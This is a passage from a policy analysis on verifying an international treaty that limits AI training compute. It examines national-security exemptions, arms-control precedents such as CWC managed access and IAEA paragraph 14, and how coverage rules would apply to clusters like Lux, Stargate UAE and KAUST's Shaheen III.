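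Harack and colleagues suggest two compromises for the early years of a treaty. Each state could exempt a small number of sites or jobs from some checks, and the limits could tighten over time. Other states could use the number and size of the exemptions to estimate roughly how much computing went to military AI. A state could also file commitments to its secret records now and reveal the records years later, when they were less sensitive. That might deter a government that feared the embarrassment of being caught, but by the time anyone discovered a lie, the hidden model would have existed for years.

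### Moving AI chips away from secrets

Governments could avoid much of this trouble by building AI data centers away from weapons sites. Harack and colleagues observe that an inspector learns little of value by walking past a row of AI chips but may learn a lot by walking past an advanced weapon. Every inspection of a data center on a weapons site therefore risks exposing the site's secrets, even if the data center has none of its own.

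Scher and Thiergart's case for keeping AI chips away from other computers is more practical. A power meter for a whole building is much less useful if the building also houses non-AI machines that use a lot of power. If a treaty body had to order an emergency shutdown, cutting the power to a mixed site could also interrupt access to a hospital's records or stop a bank's payments.

Both kinds of separation are rated "high", with the same low confidence. They are easier at new sites than at existing ones. But the United States has been moving away from separation by offering land for AI data centers on Air Force bases and at the Savannah River Site, which processes tritium for nuclear weapons.

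Separation also doesn't reduce secret computing. If the agency moved its 20,000 chips to a separate base, inspectors could account for all the work on the remaining 80,000, but the agency would still need only 35 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Militaries may also dislike a separate site because a building known to contain only secret AI is an obvious target. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to an undisclosed location.

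### What arms control has done about secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known rules for inspecting a place that holds unrelated secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at almost any site. Under the "managed access" rules in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, the host may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to testing for banned or controlled substances. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

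That last duty would be worth copying, because an agency that covered the labels on its equipment would still owe inspectors some evidence that it hadn't exceeded the limit. The rest of the procedure suits chips less well. A swab from a wall can show that a nerve agent was present without revealing anything else about the factory, but no comparable test exists for a rack of chips. A chemical plant can log off its computers to protect secrets, but inspectors at an AI data center need to check the computers themselves.

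The procedure is also too slow. The host can keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In that time, the partition could perform 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its staff would need much less time to copy the finished model and erase the records, which are easier to remove than chemical traces. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure also has little record of success.

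The United States has a much broader exclusion in its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took effect in 2009. Article 1 denies the agency access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to related places and information. The United States can also use managed access to protect such activities. Other states could accept this because the IAEA isn't trying to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty that limited American training, inspectors would have to find out what American agencies were training, so the same clause would exclude what other states most wanted to check.

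Another nuclear rule is closer to an exempt partition. Under the IAEA's standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fueling submarines. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the material and promise not to make weapons with it, but it doesn't have to reveal classified details about the project. An AI treaty could likewise require a state to declare the number of exempt chips and promise to respect the training limit. But the nuclear rule is largely untried, and chips don't get used up as submarine fuel does.

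START I, the 1991 missile treaty, shows how two uses of the same hardware can be kept at separate sites. The United States and the Soviet Union both used old ballistic missiles to put satellites into orbit. Article IV limited each country to five space-launch facilities with a total of 20 launchers, and the facilities could not overlap its missile bases. A missile's location determined which rules applied, so inspectors didn't have to guess what it was for.

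The negotiators still limited the missiles at space-launch sites, so that neither side could build up a spare arsenal and call it a space program. Both sides also had to broadcast the data from their missile test flights and not block the other's access to it. The equivalent for AI would be to put secret work at a few declared sites and cap the chips at each, but a cap low enough to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave an agency with about as many chips as a university department.

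### What inspectors could establish

At a mixed site, inspectors could count the chips, including the exempt ones if the agency let them into the room. They could confirm that no fast cable crossed the boundary and, once the methods for re-running work had matured, account for most of what the covered chips did. For the exempt chips, they could calculate the maximum amount of computing possible. That maximum would rule out almost no violations if there were 20,000 exempt chips, but it could be quite reassuring if there were only 80, or if the chips were connected only in small groups.

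At a separate site with no secret work, inspectors could do considerably better. They could visit every room, meter the whole building and ask for an explanation of every large block of computing time. The technical checks would still need years of development before inspectors could rely on them against a determined government. At a separate site that held only secret work, inspectors would again be limited to counting chips and measuring power from outside.

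Neither arrangement would show inspectors what an exempt cluster had trained, or whether an exempt model had generated training data for a covered one. Separation wouldn't reveal a hidden cluster either. To find one, inspectors would depend on tracking chips from the factory, on intelligence agencies and on people willing to talk.

Even with better sensors, states would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about acceptable risk, not technical findings. An AI treaty would involve the same kind of bargaining over the size of an exempt partition, with much less time to respond to a violation. Daley argues that discovering a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides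 information but no warning. Monthly reports on a partition that can reach the limit in 35 hours would nearly always arrive too late.

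## How the four rules classify real clusters, including changes of use and foreign hosts

How much secret training an exemption allows depends on which clusters it applies to, and the four coverage rules would exempt very different ones. This section applies the rules to four real arrangements and one hypothetical one. The real ones are Oak Ridge's Lux, Amazon's Top Secret cloud regions, the chips that South Korea's government bought for private clouds to run, and the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. In the hypothetical one, a defense ministry rents 8,000 H100s in an ordinary commercial cloud region.

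We assume that the treaty limits training but exempts governments' national security work. Under the first three rules, work counts as the government's if the government owns the chips, operates the cluster or directs the training, depending on the rule. Under the cluster-and-run rule none of these matters, so the most an agency can gain is permission to keep its data and code secret.

| Cluster | Owner rule | Operator rule | Training-organization rule | Cluster-and-run rule |
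|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Exempt if the Energy Department owns the chips, covered if AMD does | Exempt if the laboratory's contractor counts as government | Government runs exempt; AMD's and customers' runs covered | Covered |
| Amazon's Top Secret regions | Covered | Covered, unless Amazon counts as government there | Agencies' runs exempt; contractors' own runs covered | Covered; data and code stay secret |
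| South Korea's state-bought chips | Exempt | Covered | Companies' runs covered | Covered |
| Stargate UAE | Exempt only if G42 owns the chips and counts as government | Covered | OpenAI's runs covered | Covered |
| Commercial region with a ministry as tenant | Covered | Covered | Ministry's runs exempt | Covered; data and code stay secret |

### Which disagreements would free a large run

The four rules come closest to giving the same result for Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster and OpenAI is to train models there, so only the owner rule could exempt it. That exemption would matter a lot because the first phase could power about 200,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

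US export rules already distinguish companies like G42 from the Emirati government. In July 2026, the United States began letting Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry, receive advanced AI chips without a license. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, lists the approved recipients in *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). The agencies' approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or to the agencies' contractors, and G42 and its affiliate Core42 have separate entries.

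If a treaty used the same definition of government, all four rules would cover Stargate UAE. The operator rule would also cover Lux, because a contractor runs it. But it would cover the contractor-operated nuclear weapons laboratories too, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept that.

South Korea's chips are the clearest case of an exemption with no security purpose, because the owner rule would free start-ups' commercial models from the limit. Even if the 13,000 chips were no faster than H100s, they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three weeks working as one cluster. Three companies run them in separate data centers, but a third of the chips could still reach that total in about ten weeks. The same problem would arise with Lux if the Energy Department turned out to own it, because the exemption would then cover paying customers.

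In these five cases, the training-organization rule never exempts a company's own run, but it sometimes exempts agencies that the other rules would cover. An agency with 50,000 H100s in a Top Secret region could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, and the ministry with 8,000 rented chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in five weeks. The rule works as intended here, because the carve-out is meant to protect this work.

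The operator rule exempts the least, because private companies run four of the five clusters. A government could change that by putting its own staff in charge, though it would have to find people who can run a large cluster.

Drafters could also combine the tests and exempt a run only if a government body owned the chips, ran the cluster and directed the training. Almost nothing in the table would qualify, though government runs on Lux might if the department owned the chips and the contractor counted as government. The exemption would mainly cover machines that governments don't share, such as the one planned at Los Alamos for classified weapons simulations. It would be much safer, but agencies that now rent from Amazon would have to buy and run their own clusters to use it.

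### A three-month loan and a requisition

A cluster can also change use temporarily. Suppose the Energy Department lends its half of Lux's hours to a company for three months. At 40% of peak speed, the company could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold.

The training-organization rule would cover the company from its first job, and the cluster-and-run rule would already have covered the machine. Under the owner and operator rules, the loan would not change Lux's status, so if Lux was exempt before, the company's training would be exempt too.

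If a government requisitions a commercial cluster of 20,000 H100s in a crisis but leaves the title with the company, the owner rule still covers the cluster. The operator rule covers it until officials take over access and scheduling, which may be hard to date if the company's technicians keep working there. The training-organization rule exempts the ministry's runs immediately, and those runs could total about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

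The models stored on the cluster are a bigger worry than the chips. The company may have left a partly trained model there, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP so far. The ministry could resume that run, bring the total to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and return the model with the cluster. The company's own training would have stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ministry's part would be exempt.

### How nuclear material leaves inspection and returns

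Nuclear inspections face a similar problem with submarine fuel, which a state can take out of inspection under paragraph 14 of the standard agreement in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives but lets them use nuclear material for other military purposes. The committee that negotiated the agreement therefore worked from a draft that allowed such material to go uninspected, according to VCDNP (2023), a research center in Vienna.

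Under the IAEA text, the state first tells the agency about the activity. It has to promise not to make weapons and make clear that the use won't break any earlier promise to keep the material peaceful. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspection will stop.

During that time, the state reports the total amount of the material it holds and any exports of it. Inspection resumes as soon as the material goes back to peaceful use. The agency has to agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, so it can't veto the military activity.

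A training treaty that closely followed paragraph 14 would suspend inspection but keep the limit on training in force. That is a much smaller concession than the exemption assumed in the table.

States still disagree about what the paragraph permits. Under the AUKUS partnership, the United States and Britain plan to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which would use highly enriched uranium. According to a critical paper that the IAEA circulated in 2025, such a transfer has no precedent and raises "serious concerns regarding the interpretation and application of Article 14", the equivalent clause in a country's own agreement. Drafters of an AI treaty should settle the details of such clauses before anyone needs them, because this one is 50 years old and its first major use is still disputed.

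### A notice-and-return rule for chips

Paragraph 14 can't be copied unchanged, because a state that withdraws uranium has to return it or account for it, whereas chips come back intact whatever they were used for. A state could return all 20,000 requisitioned H100s on time after using them to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would need to account for chip-hours and models as well as hardware.

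The state would have to give notice before the chips could reach the treaty's limit:

time available = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second)

The last figure is an H100's speed at 40% of its peak. At that speed, 20,000 chips would take about 15 days to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a government that requisitioned them in an emergency could perhaps have a few days to report it. They would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours, so the government would have to report it the same day. A government can report a planned loan in advance, so the 14 days' notice that the draft superintelligence agreement requires before chips move would be reasonable.

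The notice would name the cluster, the number of chips and the exemption's start and end dates. Paragraph 14 requires the period to be stated only "to the extent possible", which makes sense for submarine fuel that may stay aboard for decades. A chip treaty could require a definite end date and a new notice for any extension. If the chips were overdue, the treaty body could count every extra hour as covered training at peak speed.

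Saved models need their own rule. Before the ministry took over, the operator would remove the company's models from the cluster and file cryptographic commitments to them, so that inspectors could later tell whether one had changed. The ministry would remove its own storage when it left.

If the ministry released a model, the treaty could add to the model's earlier total the most computation the borrowed chips could have performed, unless the ministry proved that it had used less. The half-trained model in the example would return with a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the treaty could then bar the company from training or using it. This would be harsh on a company that had no say in the requisition, but the company would still have its own copy from before the requisition.

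Another clause in the IAEA agreement suits a shared cluster. A state can have small quantities of nuclear material exempted from inspection, up to a kilogram in total for materials such as plutonium. But if the state wants to store or process exempt material together with inspected material, it must arrange for the exempt material to come under inspection again. By analogy, an exempt partition would lose its exemption if anyone connected it to covered chips with a fast cable.

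When a ministry lends exempt chips to a company, coverage would have to begin before the company's first job. Inspectors would count the chips, install their meters and check that the ministry had left no model behind, which might take several days of a three-month loan. Some ministries would probably rather leave the chips idle than let inspectors into the room. Companies would then have less computing time, but the treaty's controls would be no weaker.

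### Host state and home state

When a cluster is abroad, two or more governments may each have a claim to be the one that must send these notices and give access to the site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so an American developer's home state is usually also the host state.

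That could change, because companies build where they can get power soonest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting delays from the war with Iran. They rank the UAE the most competitive of the ten countries they studied.

Only the host state can admit inspectors to the country and protect them while they work, but it may know little about what a foreign developer is training there. The developer's home state can order the developer to produce its training records, wherever the chips are, and punish it for lying. It makes sense for the host state to answer for the number of chips and access to the site, and for the home state to answer for the training run. If the operator comes from a third country, that country would have to let it release records of the computing hours its customers used.

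Under the IAEA's standard nuclear agreement, each state accepts inspection of civilian nuclear work on its own soil and of any such work abroad that it controls or has jurisdiction over. Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover Stargate UAE through the Emirates, because the site is there, and through the United States, because OpenAI is based there. If one of them stayed out of the treaty, the other would still have duties, but inspectors could do little without the host's cooperation.

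The nuclear agreement also prevents gaps in responsibility when material moves abroad. The agency ends its safeguards in the exporting state only after the receiving state has assumed responsibility. An exporting state could likewise remain responsible for AI chips until the host state had entered them in its register.

A company's home state can change. The American rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), requires G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. If they became U.S. companies, responsibility for their training could pass from the UAE to the United States without any change to their clusters. A treaty should therefore assign responsibility for a training run to the company's home state when the run begins, and let it pass to a new home state only when that state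 accepts the run's full record.

The host state can also become the user. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. If the UAE requisitioned part of Stargate for its armed forces, it would be responsible for the training as well as the site and would have to give the notice. OpenAI might not be free to tell anyone about this, so the United States should at least have to report that an American developer had lost control of the chips.

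When a government agency trains on rented chips abroad, each government could be tempted to call the work exempt and leave the other to declare it. The treaty could let only the agency's own government claim the exemption and still require the host state to count the chips. A small host might then learn how much of its data center capacity a foreign intelligence service was using.

Any of these arrangements can fail in wartime. Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. Inspectors couldn't safely visit a site under attack, and the operator might move its work to another country within hours.

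### American license conditions in the Gulf

The country that supplies the chips can also impose conditions. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Washington authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. If a GB300 equals about two and a half H100s, each company's full allowance of chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

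The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which it did not list, and promised continuing checks on compliance. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that an earlier license allowed chips to go only to American companies operating in the UAE, and none to G42.

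More is publicly known about Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers the machine's ordinary processors and a smaller cluster called Ibex. The terms forbid "military, national security and/or intelligence work". The university screens users against an American government list, and projects on Shaheen III must describe all their activities at least every three months.

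These terms predate the partition that matters most for AI, which has 2,800 NVIDIA chips, each containing an H100. The computer maker HPE transferred ownership of those chips to the university in October 2025, under conditions in an American export license, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days and 10²⁵ in about 15 weeks.

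The university controls access to this partition separately. KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU* guide tells users to log in through a virtual desktop with special accounts, and the university restricts their access when they travel to countries under an American arms embargo. Each user can have 64 chips by default and must justify a request for more. In a year, 64 chips could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the default would keep a single user just below the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement. The university presumably set this default to share the machine fairly, but a treaty could use the same kind of cap.

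KAUST's arrangement is evidence that an operator can run one part of a machine under stricter rules than the rest. The public terms for the older systems ban secret government work from the machine, so inspectors would not have to work around an exempt partition. Public documents don't make clear whether the license for the newer chips includes the same ban.

The most favorable account is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal. It presents Shaheen III and G42's "Regulated Technology Environment" as proof that checks needn't slow down AI work, and describes G42's controls as validated by the US government. Alvarez & Marsal has a stake in that conclusion. It discloses that it is the approved security consultant for the KAUST partition and that its team helped design G42's system while at another firm. It also concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including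 individually negotiated licenses and support from heads of state. The official documents confirm that Washington set conditions, but they don't show how well G42's controls work.

The United States has since relaxed its approach to the UAE through the July 2026 rule, which lets G42, Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips there without individual licenses. The published list contains no reporting conditions for those chips, so it is unclear which of the 2025 requirements apply to new shipments. BIS (2026) linked the change to Emirati promises to match the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States.

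A supplier's conditions are therefore a weak basis for a treaty. The United States can drop them as part of a trade deal, and the reports go to an American bureau that has no duty to share them with China or anyone else. A treaty body could still borrow the method of making buyers agree to reporting and access before they receive the chips. Chip-producing states would have to agree to make inspection by the treaty body a condition of every large sale, including sales to friendly states.

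### Data embassies

Some host states have promised not to enter certain data centers without permission. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps government data and backup systems at a site in Luxembourg, which both countries call a data embassy. The agreement's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill that approved it. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, except in emergencies such as a fire, and the premises are exempt from search and requisition. Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from legal process. Monaco opened a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

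These sites protect records, and there is no sign that either country trains AI in them. But if a state put 20,000 AI chips under the same guarantees, the host couldn't admit inspectors. The Estonian agreement forbids any use that conflicts with international law, which could include a treaty limit on training, but Luxembourg would have no way to go in and check.

A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would apply the idea to AI. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub, including "private" and "extended" hubs. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data center for its own use under its own laws. In an extended hub, a company would run one under a foreign country's laws, and that country's government would have to guarantee the company's compliance, as Pinsent Masons explains. It isn't clear whether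 Saudi Arabia has enacted the law.

The third kind, the "virtual" hub, would divide authority over a single machine between two states. A Saudi-registered cloud company would run it, but a foreign state's law would apply to its customers' content. According to Al Tamimi & Company (2025), that state's authorities would have powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over it. Saudi officials could presumably let inspectors count the chips, but only the foreign state could order a customer to hand over its training data. Bahrain already has a law on cloud services for foreign customers, which Al Tamimi & Company also calls a data embassy law.

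Data embassies make it risky to rely on the host state alone. A treaty would need both the host and the foreign state to consent to inspection in advance, and to agree that no bilateral promise of immunity overrides that consent. If the foreign state hadn't joined the treaty, the host should refuse to give such immunity to any cluster above the treaty's size limit, because the immunity would be hard to undo later. Luxembourg, for example, can end its agreement with Estonia only with 24 months' notice, and even then it must return the equipment unexamined.
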